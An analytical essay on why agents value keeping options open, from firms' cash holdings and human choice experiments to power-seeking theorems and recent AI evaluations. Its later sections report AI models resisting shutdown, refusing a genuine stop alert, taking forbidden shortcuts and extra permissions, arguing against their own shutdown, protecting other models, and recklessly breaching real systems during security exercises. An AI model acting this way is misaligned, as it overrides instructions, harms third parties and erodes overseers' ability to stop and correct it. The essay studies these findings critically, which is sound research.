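The two main rival explanations are tax and managers' self-interest. US companies used to owe tax on foreign profits when they brought them home, and Foley, Hartzell and colleagues (2007), in *Why Do Firms Hold So Much Cash?*, found that firms facing a larger tax bill held more cash, and held it abroad. These firms held some of their cash to postpone tax rather than to save it for opportunities. Managers may also like cash because it lets them fund their plans without persuading investors. Opler and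 colleagues found that successful firms accumulated more cash than would be expected if managers cared only about shareholders' wealth, though this excess did not lead to much extra spending in the short run. Bates and colleagues found no consistent evidence that managers' self-interest explained the later increase in cash holdings.

The average share of cash can also rise without any firm becoming more cautious. In *The Evolution of Corporate Cash*, Graham and Leary (2018) traced the rise since 1980 to new technology and health companies that held a lot of cash from the start. Within existing firms, the share of cash was flat or falling on average, so most of them were not giving up more for flexibility over time.

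## Whether people pay too much or too little for open options

Outsiders can't easily tell from a firm's records whether it paid too much for an option, because they seldom know what its managers knew. But in an experiment, the researcher sets both the option's value and the cost of keeping it. In some experiments people pay too much for options, in others they give them up too soon, and in a few they would rather not have them.

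### Doors that vanish

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had 157 people on a university campus play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Each player had 100 clicks. Clicking inside a room paid a random sum that averaged 3 cents in every room. Clicking on a door moved the player to another room but paid nothing. For some players the doors stayed open. For the others, a door shrank with every click the player made elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 such clicks, but clicking on it before then restored it to full size.

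Players whose doors could vanish changed rooms 16.7 times on average, while players with permanent doors changed 7.5 times. About 14 well-timed moves are enough to keep all three doors open to the end, so the first group moved enough to keep every option. They earned 14 percent less than someone who stayed in one room, and the players with permanent doors earned 8 percent less. The game was worth only about $3, so the threat of losing doors reduced the average player's earnings by less than 30 cents.

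Some of this switching was sensible, because nobody had told the players that the rooms paid the same on average. To test how much this mattered, Shin and Ariely ran a 50-click version with 105 people. They let some practise in the same rooms first, and told others that the averages were equal. Both groups switched less than players with no information, but vanishing doors still led to more switching than permanent ones, and that gap didn't shrink significantly. Players last visited the first room they abandoned at about click 10 when doors were permanent, and at click 27 when doors could vanish.

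In a third experiment, with 86 people, some players paid 3 cents for each move as well as losing a click. They moved 6.7 times on average, compared with 10.8 for those who lost only the click, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Vanishing doors again more than doubled the number of moves. Shin and Ariely conclude that the tendency to keep doors open persists even when the cost is explicit and twice as high. But they also report that a click inside a room paid 10 cents on average, which would mean the charge raised the cost of moving by only 30 percent. The nearly 40 percent drop in moves would then suggest that players were quite sensitive to the price.

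The last experiment tested why people do this. Some of its 91 players could bring back a vanished door by pressing a button, at a charge of 0, 6 or 30 cents. If bringing it back is free, a player who lets a door vanish gives up nothing, so someone who only wants to be able to use the door later has no reason to protect it. The results were:

| What happens to a neglected door | Average number of moves |
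|---|---|
| It stays open | 6.1 |
| It vanishes, but the player can reopen it free | 10.4 |
| It vanishes, and reopening it costs 6 cents | 13.0 |
| It vanishes, and reopening it costs 30 cents | 12.1 |
| It vanishes for good | 12.8 |

Shin and Ariely infer that people dislike losing an option, whether or not they have any use for it. The groups averaged fewer than 20 people, so the experiment can't show that free reopening made no difference. But the gap between the first two rows is statistically significant, and a wish for flexibility doesn't explain it. The sight of a shrinking door doesn't seem to explain it either, since a separate test varied how visible the shrinking was and found no effect on what players did.

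People do let poor options go when they can recognise them. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When all nine rooms had the same average payoff, players with vanishing doors typically kept four to six doors to the end. When some rooms averaged 1 point, some 3 and some 5, players kept only one to three. The differences in Shin and Ariely's last experiment were much smaller, with averages of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents. Moving used up a click, so even a player in the 3-cent room who knew which room was best would gain by moving there only with more than seven clicks left (with n clicks left, 3.5 × (n − 1) > 3n only when n > 7).

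Keeping spare options may also be a good habit that happens to work badly in the game. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, point out that an animal eating from one patch of food gradually uses it up and will soon need another. To test the idea, they had 63 students play slot machines in three imaginary casinos. They told the students that the machines in one casino paid more the longer someone kept playing, those in another paid less, and those in the third stayed the same. In fact, all of them stayed the same. Where the students expected no change, the threat of losing rooms raised the average number of moves from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was much larger where they expected payouts to fall, so they were responding to how useful they thought a spare room would be. But the threat also led to extra moves where they expected payouts to rise, even though the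 best plan there was to pick one machine and stay.

### Paying for the right to decide

People may also want to make a decision themselves, even if someone else would make it just as well. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this wish separately from the benefits of deciding. They found the terms on which people would hand a decision to someone else, then asked the same people to value the resulting gambles when no one's right to decide was at stake. A large majority valued the right to decide beyond its effect on their earnings.

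Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz to measure something similar. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a question correctly. They had already estimated each person's chance of success, so the researchers could distinguish a wish for control from overconfidence. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time if they had cared only about money. They did so 64.9 percent of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of the expected winnings for control.

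People varied widely around this average. A draft of the same work, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), reports somewhat different totals but gives more detail about its 108 participants, who could win $20 on a bet. The researchers could work out a consistent personal price for 69 of them. By their stricter method, 45 would pay nothing for control, six would pay to avoid it, and 18 would pay for it, giving up about $3 of expected winnings on average. Participants favoured themselves most clearly when their own chance of winning and their partner's were within ten percentage points of each other, but they nearly always bet on the partner when the partner's chance was more than 20 points higher.

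Betting on oneself doesn't keep more options open than betting on someone else. A person with a strong taste for control might end up with fewer options, for example by refusing to hire an adviser who could find better ones. The study by Bartling and colleagues bears more directly on what options are worth, because someone who keeps the right to decide also keeps the choices that go with it.

### Investing too early

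In the experiments described so far, people held on to options for longer than their earnings justified. In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) found that people invested too early instead. Participants decided when to pay a fixed cost for an investment whose value moved at random. They could invest only once, and the opportunity might expire before they invested. As in McDonald and Siegel's model, the best policy was to wait until the value exceeded the cost by a certain margin.

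Participants came close to the best policy when this margin was small. In the three versions of the game with a larger margin, they invested too early on average. Still, they waited for higher values when the best threshold was higher, and by the last 20 rounds they were approaching it. The gas companies in Oklahoma that drilled too early had much larger sums at stake but fewer chances to practise.

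A single motive could explain why people keep worthless doors open but give up a valuable chance to wait. A player who hates to see an opportunity disappear will spend clicks on a door that is about to close, and may also invest early for fear that the investment will expire. But people might also invest early simply because they haven't yet worked out what waiting is worth.

### Wanting fewer options

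Le Lec and Tarroux (2020), in *On Attitudes to Choice*, asked people to value menus of different sizes. According to an earlier version, *On attitude towards choice*, they measured this by how much money people would accept instead of each menu. People valued a menu at less than its best item alone, and adding an inferior item lowered the value further. They valued a menu more when its inferior items were better.

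Le Lec and Tarroux offer two explanations. People may be afraid that they will choose badly later. Suppose a menu has two items, worth 10 and 4, and someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they will pick the worse one. The menu is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 to them. If the worse item were worth 8, the menu would be worth 9.8. Alternatively, people may judge a menu as a whole, without thinking about which item they will end up with. Someone who weighted the better item at 90 percent and the other at 10 percent would get the same two values.

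The difference affects whether people are making a mistake. Someone who actually chooses badly one time in ten is right to give up as much as 0.6 to have the inferior item taken away, but someone who would always pick the best item gets nothing in return for giving up 0.6.

The same person can also like choice in one case and avoid it in another. *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences* reports that people's attitudes vary from menu to menu and depend on how they feel about the alternatives. The experiment's main hypothesis was that these attitudes depend on whether people find the alternatives hard to compare and when they expect that difficulty to be resolved. So there may be no single value that a person places on flexibility. The size of a menu can also change what people choose from it. In *How choice proliferation affects revealed preferences*, people picked familiar items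 more often when the menu was larger, possibly to avoid the work of assessing the unfamiliar ones.

Some people give up options because they don't trust themselves. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment with a bank in the Philippines, which offered a savings account that locked customers' money away until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so an ideal saver would have had no reason to want it. The researchers offered it to 710 randomly chosen customers, and 202 of them, or 28 percent, opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the customers who received the offer than in a comparison group. Most customers declined the account, but the study shows that a sizeable minority will restrict access to their own money without being paid to.

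Workers also sometimes use their options to commit themselves. In *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating*, participants chose contracts that presented missing a target as a loss, because they expected this to make them work harder. They benefited from this commitment, and having a choice of contract also improved their performance, apart from any benefit of getting a contract that suited them.

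### Choices people can take back

People can also want an option but misjudge how it will affect them. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, recruited 64 Harvard students for a photography course. Each student printed two photographs and had to give one up. Some students could swap the prints at any time in the next few days, and for others the choice was final. Those who could swap liked their print less. Students who were asked to predict their feelings didn't expect the chance to swap to matter. In a later study with art posters, most participants said they would rather be able to change their minds.

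Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people find reasons to like what they can't change. Someone who can't return a small sports car may come to enjoy feeling like an astronaut in a capsule, while someone who can return it keeps noticing how cramped it is. If this is right, keeping the option to return something has a drawback that people don't foresee, unlike the effort of reading the refund terms on a plane ticket.

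The right to change one's mind can still be worth having. A student who chose the wrong print would gain by swapping it, and a car buyer may discover a serious fault. The value of the right depends on how likely such discoveries are and how much enjoyment the buyer loses while the choice is still reversible. A refund period probably makes more sense for a car than for a print, because a buyer learns much more from driving a car for a few days than from looking at a print for a few days.

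### Too many jams?

The best-known evidence against large menus is Iyengar and Lepper's *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting table in a California supermarket with either 24 jams or six. Sixty percent of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display, compared with 40 percent at the smaller one. But only 3 percent of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one. That is about two buyers for every 100 people who walked past the larger display, and 12 for the smaller one.

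Later experiments generally did not find such a large effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. On average, having more options made almost no difference. The effect was 0.02 standard deviations, and even 0.2 would usually count as small. Scheibehenne had also tried to repeat the jam experiment and had not found the effect.

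An average close to zero can hide large effects in opposite directions, and the results varied a good deal between experiments. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants to find out why. They concluded that more options are likely to cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, when people are unsure what they want, and when they intend to choose something rather than browse.

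The two analyses are compatible. A shopper who knows that she wants strawberry jam can ignore the other 23 jars, just as an agent that can stop searching early loses nothing when the menu gets longer. Someone who has no favourite and feels obliged to compare all 24 may leave without buying any. Researchers often design these experiments to produce overload in one condition and remove it in another, so the second analysis is better evidence about what causes overload than about how often it happens in ordinary shops. Most of the experiments also measure whether people buy something or are happy with it, not how much they would give up to have a shorter menu.

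### Do people seek empowerment?

People might also prefer situations in which they can bring about many different results, without having any particular result in mind. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a way to measure how far a situation allows this. Unlike POWER, their measure involves no rewards or goals. It is

empowerment = max I(A; S), taking the best probabilities for the actions A.

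Here A is the action or series of actions the agent takes, and S is what it senses afterwards. The quantity I(A; S), called mutual information, is the number of bits that someone who saw S would learn about A. If each action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results, so four possible results give 2 bits. If results depend partly on chance, it is lower. The last column below converts bits back into an equivalent number of futures that the agent could reach reliably:

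| What the agent can do | Empowerment | Equivalent number of futures |
|---|---|---|
| Press either of two buttons, each of which always lights its own lamp | 1 bit | 2 |
| The same, but each button lights the wrong lamp 10 percent of the time | 0.53 bits | 1.4 |
| The same, but each button lights a lamp at random | 0 bits | 1 |
| Press either of the buttons in the first row, or a third that lights one of the same two lamps at random | 1 bit | 2 |
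| Press any of four buttons, each of which always lights its own lamp | 2 bits | 4 |

The third button in the fourth row gives the agent another action but no new future. Empowerment also doesn't measure how good the futures are, so a choice of four bad futures counts for as much as a choice of four good ones. An agent that always maximised empowerment might never do anything useful with the options it had gathered.

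*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) looked for this tendency in 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players begin with four elements, such as water and fire, and combine them to make new objects, which they can combine in turn. There are 720 objects to find. The researchers found that players favoured both combinations that seemed likely to work and those that seemed likely to produce objects with many further uses. The second preference disappeared in a version of the game that removed the objects' recognisable meanings, because players could no longer guess which objects would be useful.

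The sample is very large, but the game is weak evidence of what people would give up for options. Players keep every object for the rest of the game, so an object requires nothing more from them after the attempt that makes it. Someone who only wanted to discover as many objects as possible would also do well to start with the most versatile ones. The players may therefore have valued further possibilities for their own sake, as Brändle and colleagues suggest, or as a way to collect more objects.

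### Whether one explanation fits

A dislike of losing options fits the door game best, since it explains why people protect doors they could reopen for free. It could also explain early investment, if players were afraid the opportunity would expire. It doesn't explain why savers in the Philippines chose to lock up their own money.

A taste for control explains why people bet on themselves, but it doesn't explain why players in the door game moved more often only when doors could vanish, since they had full control over their moves in every version. The effort of thinking may explain why people fall back on familiar items when a menu is long. But in the door game, people avoiding that effort would settle in one room, because keeping three doors open takes more attention.

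Inexperience explains at least some of the early investment, since people improved with practice. But people still protected doors after 100 practice clicks. Perhaps this is because players who keep moving never see how much more they would have earned by staying in one room. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since telling players that the rooms paid the same didn't remove the effect either.

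More of the results fit a looser idea, that people give too much weight to whatever is easiest to notice. A closing door is easier to notice than a few lost cents, and the right to swap a photograph is easier to appreciate than the satisfaction it will take away. An investor can see today's profit but has to work out the value of waiting. This idea doesn't cover everything, though. The Philippine savers acted on a problem they could only foresee, and charging players for each move in the door game made them move less but didn't remove the effect of the threat of doors closing.

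Whatever the explanation, an agent's willingness to give something up to keep an option open is weak evidence that the option serves its goals. The players in the first door game wanted to earn as much as they could, but they earned less because they kept their doors open.

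## Whether the argument carries over to trained AI systems

Trained AI systems rarely behave optimally, so the 2021 theorems about optimal policies might not apply to them. Researchers have since looked for similar results about agents that don't optimise, and about the goals that training doesn't rule out. They have also begun to test whether AI systems keep options that they don't need or aren't supposed to have.

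### Agents that settle for good enough

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that an agent doesn't have to choose the best outcome to favour the larger of two sets of outcomes. The result depends on whether changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice, a property they call retargetability. Suppose a rule chooses between a small set of outcomes A and a larger set B, depending on some setting, such as a utility function. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some relabelling turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n relabellings do this, and no two of them ever lead to the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

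Their example is a game of Pac-Man that can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. A rule that picks the ending with the highest utility is retargetable from the ghost to the fruit, because swapping the ghost's utility with either fruit's redirects it. A rule that goes to the ghost only when a dial numbered from one to six is at one is also retargetable, even though it uses no utilities. A rule that always goes to the ghost is not retargetable.

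Satisficers can be retargetable too. Suppose the first door leads to one outcome and the second leads to three. The four outcomes have utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent picks at random between the two with a utility of at least 3. In 12 of the 24 ways to assign the utilities, both of these are behind the second door, so the agent goes there. In the other 12, one is behind each door and the agent is equally likely to choose either, so no assignment favours the first door.

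This satisficer already knows what is behind both doors. The kind that Simon described has to look, and takes the first acceptable outcome it finds. If the first door is closer and the agent starts there, its standard makes a large difference. The table gives the chance that the agent ends up behind the second door, averaged over the 24 assignments:

| Agent's standard | Acceptable outcomes | Picks at random among them | Looks behind the first door first |
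|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 4 | 75% | 0% |

Lowering the standard does nothing to the first agent's preference for the larger set, but it reverses the second agent's.

A penalty for using the larger set can have the same effect. Suppose going through the second door subtracts 1.5 from the utility of whatever is behind it. The best outcome there is now worth at most 2.5, so an agent with a standard of 3 will never choose it, even if it knows what is behind both doors. The theorem doesn't apply, because relabelling moves utilities between outcomes but leaves the penalty attached to the door. If the penalty were 1 or less, more assignments would still lead the agent to the second door than to the first. Retargetability therefore extends the argument to agents that are far from optimal, but it doesn't remove the need to compare the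 value of the larger set with the penalty for using it.

### Goals that training leaves open

Thorstad objected to counting relabelled goals because training makes some goals much more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training by counting only the goals compatible with it. These are the reward functions for which everything the agent learned to do in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end were both compatible with this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

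Suppose a trained agent reaches an unfamiliar situation in which it can shut down or carry on. The rewards of states it never visited had no effect on its training, so swapping them among those states produces another goal compatible with that training. If shutdown was the best choice, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent could keep returning to makes carrying on better. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals that favour one choice over the other favour carrying on, which is 90 percent for nine states and 99 percent for 99.

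Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, and each goal compatible with its training must be equally likely. The agent must be patient and unable to return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. No state can have a negative reward, so the agent never loses reward by continuing to run. An agent that lost a point for every step it kept running might prefer to stop.

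The assumption that goals are equally likely is probably the most important, and Thorstad's objection applies to it too. Trained systems tend to treat new cases like the old ones they resemble, so a system that had learned to comply with requests to stop would presumably be more likely to comply with an unfamiliar request than a count of relabellings suggests.

Turner has become more doubtful about what the theorems show. Turner and Tadepalli had already noted that reward changes a system during training without ensuring that the system will try to obtain reward. Turner later agreed with a critic that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. In Turner's later view, the theorems reveal something interesting about the utility functions an agent might use internally when it plans, but not about the best policy for a reward function. Determining whether a trained system plans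 this way, and what it plans for, requires evidence about the system itself.

### Self-preservation or an unfinished task?

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, which learn to produce text from a vast number of examples. When developers give such a model access to software, it can act as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses what he considers the most comprehensive test of whether trained AI systems resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

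The rate depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, it fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent after they clarified that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and it fell to 2 percent only when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

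A team at Google DeepMind had examined an earlier version of this test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and other models had sometimes resisted. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) argues that the models were unsure which of two instructions to follow. The team used a strict definition of compliance, under which a model failed if it did anything other than proceed directly to shutdown, including trying to submit its answers early. Gemini's results were:

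| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than the maths, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 trials. The last three results also held for o3 and o4-mini, in 500 trials each. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate of resistance in that setting is unlikely to exceed about 0.3 percent. In 89 percent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite a warning, the reasoning it wrote before acting included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

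In the discussion that followed, one critic replied that instrumental convergence predicts exactly these results. A system that is switched off can't finish its maths, so it has a reason to stay on, and in these tests clear instructions outweighed that reason. A member of the team distinguished this "narrow" reasoning from a general tendency to seek self-preservation whatever the task. The critic thought the distinction made little difference to the danger, since an agent that worked out the value of staying on afresh for each task would behave much like one that always wanted to stay on. The team member answered that the distinction matters a lot if people can set an agent's goals and limits through instructions, because they can then tell it that allowing shutdown takes priority.

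The results support both of them on different points. Staying on was useful to the models while they had answers to submit, and they stopped resisting being turned off once they had submitted them. Similarly, the driver with a known address values a road only if it leads to the mill. The results are evidence that models will sometimes protect a means to an assigned end, but not that they want to keep running in case it proves useful later.

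Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from the 13-model study: nothing harmful was at stake, the study used a single task, most of the resistance that persisted despite instructions came from one model, and clearer instructions could remove the behaviour. The last reason is weaker than it looks because Google DeepMind's tests did not include Grok 4, the model that showed most of the persistent resistance.

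### Access and resources that the task does not need

When an agent takes more access than it needs to finish a task, the unfinished task is a less obvious explanation. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a computer system, with instructions to use no more access than necessary. The study looked for actions beyond what each task required, such as gathering extra resources, widening the agent's own permissions or arranging to keep access afterwards. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks across all seven models.

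Another AI model, acting as a judge, flagged 51 of these tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed about 40 of them, or 1.4 percent of the total. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6 percent. When the researchers told a model to seek power, the judge flagged every run, so the low rates are probably not due to the judge missing obvious cases.

In two of the conditions, the researchers warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests. The warning did not raise the overall share of tasks that the judge flagged, which was 2 percent without the warning or any mention of oversight and 1 percent with the warning alone. But Claude Opus 4.6 often responded to the threat by returning to tasks it had failed and trying to fix them, stating openly that it wanted to get above 70 percent. It was spending extra effort to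 stay in operation, although the warning may also have worked as an instruction to reach a target score.

Some apparent power-seeking had other causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it treated a visible list of future tasks as permission to start them and guessed at instructions that nobody had given it. Several models also refused a genuine security alert telling them to stop work. Claude Opus 4.6 refused it 60 to 70 percent of the time because it thought an impostor had sent it, while GPT-5.2 refused it in about 40 percent of runs and asked for better proof that the alert was authentic. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately. The cause may matter little to a person who can't stop an agent, but self-preservation and suspicion call for different remedies.

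In this test, agents only had to depart from their instructions to get extra access. Agents that valued options for their own sake should have found that access attractive, but most did not take it. However, the tasks were short, with at most 25 turns each. Flagged behaviour was more common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns (8.7 percent) than in those that took five or fewer (1.0 percent), so longer and harder work might produce more of it.

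### When the extra option is useful

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied how useful an extra option was. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as spending another team's budget or keeping a machine running past its closing time. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rates in six of the eight conditions were:

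| Shortcut | Approved procedure | Share of runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | Works | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, useful, and success is "critical" | Works | 1.9% |
| Unclear policy, useful | Works | 6.7% |
| Permitted, useful | Works | 8.1% |
| Permitted, useless | Works | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, useful | Blocked | 17.6% |

The fourth and fifth rows differ only in whether the shortcut helped with the task. When it didn't, models almost never took it, even though they were allowed to. Between the first and last rows, the shortcut became the only way to succeed, and models took it about nine times as often. So they responded to what the shortcut would do for the task, and telling them that success was critical made no difference.

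Much of this happens because the model has been unable to finish its task. In a separate review of cases where a model took the shortcut to serve its task, the model had tried the approved procedure first 89 percent of the time. In a small follow-up where that procedure was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to four, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. An agent has less to gain from breaking a rule if it can report a blocked task without failing it.

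Even when the procedure was blocked, the models did not take the shortcut in more than four out of five runs, and they usually left the task unfinished. They apparently gave more weight to obeying the policy than to finishing the task, but the experiment can't show how much more.

### Imitation and reward

A model can also argue for its own survival because it has learned from text that does so. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single answers to questions such as whether they were alive. Some of the answers explained why the model's continued operation mattered. In later conversations of up to eight turns, a model trained this way argued against shutdown by citing unfinished work and what it had learned about its users. In one conversation, as a university help-desk assistant, it argued clearly for being kept but did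 not refuse or deceive anyone. The effect was strongest when the training answers gave the model a personal stake. Imitating the examples is enough to produce this behavior, even though it can look like an agent weighing the value of staying on.

Imitation might also explain why models sometimes protect one another. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, possibly because they had learned from human writing about protecting others. An agent does not generally gain options by keeping another agent running, so the value of keeping its own options open does not explain this behavior well.

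Training by reward is the more natural place to look for instrumental reasoning, because it strengthens whatever leads to success. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through this kind of training. They gave 76 prompts to 16 successive versions of the model, and another AI model judged whether each answer showed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour:

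| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38% |
| After 200 steps of reward for correct answers | 46% |
| After 800 steps | 22% |
| Final version | 12% |

The last figure was below the starting point, but it should have been the highest if rewarding success steadily taught a model to seek power. However, the model was rewarded for answers that a computer could check, such as solutions to maths problems, which rarely require a model to acquire anything or stay in operation. Training on long real-world tasks might have a different effect. The prompts also tested what the model wrote, not what it did. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of answers at the peak, compared with 88 percent for the final version, so the fall below the starting point is better established than the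 height of the peak.

### Recklessness in real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

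Anthropic identified two problems. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, but separate copies of the model that researchers showed the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise a real system. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete the exercise. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the system was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

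The investigation found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. In one incident, the model stopped when it realised its target was real, though reruns suggest this was partly luck. When Anthropic recreated the main incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

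These incidents support part of Bostrom's argument better than the shutdown tests do. Mythos 5 had a trivial goal, yet it sought accounts, money and other people's credentials because they would help it find the answer. But it used what it obtained to take the next step, and doesn't seem to have gathered any of it as a reserve for later.

The models also failed to pause and find out whether the systems were real before doing something irreversible, an option that an agent concerned about harm would have valued. As in the example of the valley and the dam, waiting for that information would have been worthwhile if the possible harm mattered enough compared with the delay. A system can therefore be dangerous because it gives too little weight to waiting, even if it has no interest in power beyond its task.

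### A test with a price

None of these experiments measures how much an agent would give up for an option. The shutdown tests and *SysAdmin* make an agent choose between obedience and an option, but obedience has no obvious unit. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues come closest, because they compare a useful shortcut with a useless one, but they don't vary how much the agent must give up for the useful one. *SurvAIval* (2026) identifies eight pressures that may increase self-preservation, one of which is how much an agent stands to lose if it is seen preserving itself. Each pressure has only a high and a low setting, which isn't enough to find the most an agent would give up.

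A priced test could be fairly simple. Suppose an agent has one job left, worth 100 points, and a 20 percent chance of needing a second database to finish it. Before it finds out, it can pay a fee in points to keep its access to the database. If it gives up access and then needs it, it scores nothing. The instructions allow either choice. Paying the fee guarantees 100 points minus the fee, while giving up access yields 80 on average, so an agent that wants the highest average score should pay up to 20. Researchers could raise the fee until the agent stopped paying, and then change what the fee buys:

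| What the fee buys | Most that an agent seeking only points should pay |
|---|---|
| A database it will certainly need | 100 |
| A database it has a 20 percent chance of needing | 20 |
| A database it will certainly not need | 0 |
| An extra hour of running after its last job | 0 |

If the agent paid in either of the last two rows, an unfinished task couldn't explain it. The agent would be behaving like the people who clicked to protect doors they could reopen for free. It could still be imitating human behavior from its training text, so researchers would want to compare versions of a model trained on different text.

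An agent might also give up more than 20 points in the second row because it dislikes risk. With a fee of 25, it chooses between a certain 75 points and an 80 percent chance of 100. Researchers could offer the same choice as a plain bet, without the database. An agent that takes the certain 75 in both versions is avoiding risk, but if it does so only when the 75 comes with access, it is giving up expected points for the option itself.

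Some of the methods for such a test already exist. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses models' choices to infer what they would pay for various features, and examines when such estimates make economic sense. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model had a measurable attitude to risk when its instructions left the choice open, but that its preferences changed with how the options were presented. Researchers would therefore have to repeat each choice with different wording and ordering. If rewording alone moved the highest fee an agent would pay from 5 to 60 points, they could not report a single price.

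Timing matters too. An agent that would give up no points to keep running after its last job might still give up as many as 100 to avoid a shutdown halfway through that job, so a test at one of these moments would not predict what it would do at the other.

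## Whether keeping one's own options open means taking power from others

An agent can keep its own options open without reducing anyone else's. The argument that advanced AI would be catastrophic also requires that an agent go beyond protecting its options and take control away from people, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Whether an agent has reason to do so depends a good deal on which other agents are present and what they will do.

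### When a rival can move first

The factory that cost $1,600 was worth $600 to a firm that built it at once and $773 to one that waited a year for news about the price. Those figures assume that nobody else can build in the meantime. Now suppose that two firms want to build in a town with room for only one factory. The firm that gets the site gains the same $600 or $773 as before, and the other can open only a small workshop worth $100. If both want the site in the same year, a fair draw decides who gets it. One firm's average gains are:

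| | Rival builds now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | $350 | $600 |
| Wait a year | $100 | $437 |

Building now is better whatever the rival does, so both firms try to build now and average $350, although they would have averaged $437 if both had waited. Acting early to stop a rival from acting first is called pre-emption. The news about the price is still just as useful, but the holding cost of the option to wait now includes the risk of losing the site.

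The strength of that pressure depends on how bad it is to come second. If the workshop were worth $500, each firm would do best to copy the other, building now if its rival did and waiting if its rival waited. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, similarly found that two firms with competing research projects could end up in different equilibria (sets of choices that no firm would gain by changing on its own). In one, competition reduces the value of the firms' options and one firm invests before the other. In another, both wait even longer than a firm without a rival would. Rivals can also make waiting more attractive by revealing information, as neighbouring gas firms did in Oklahoma.

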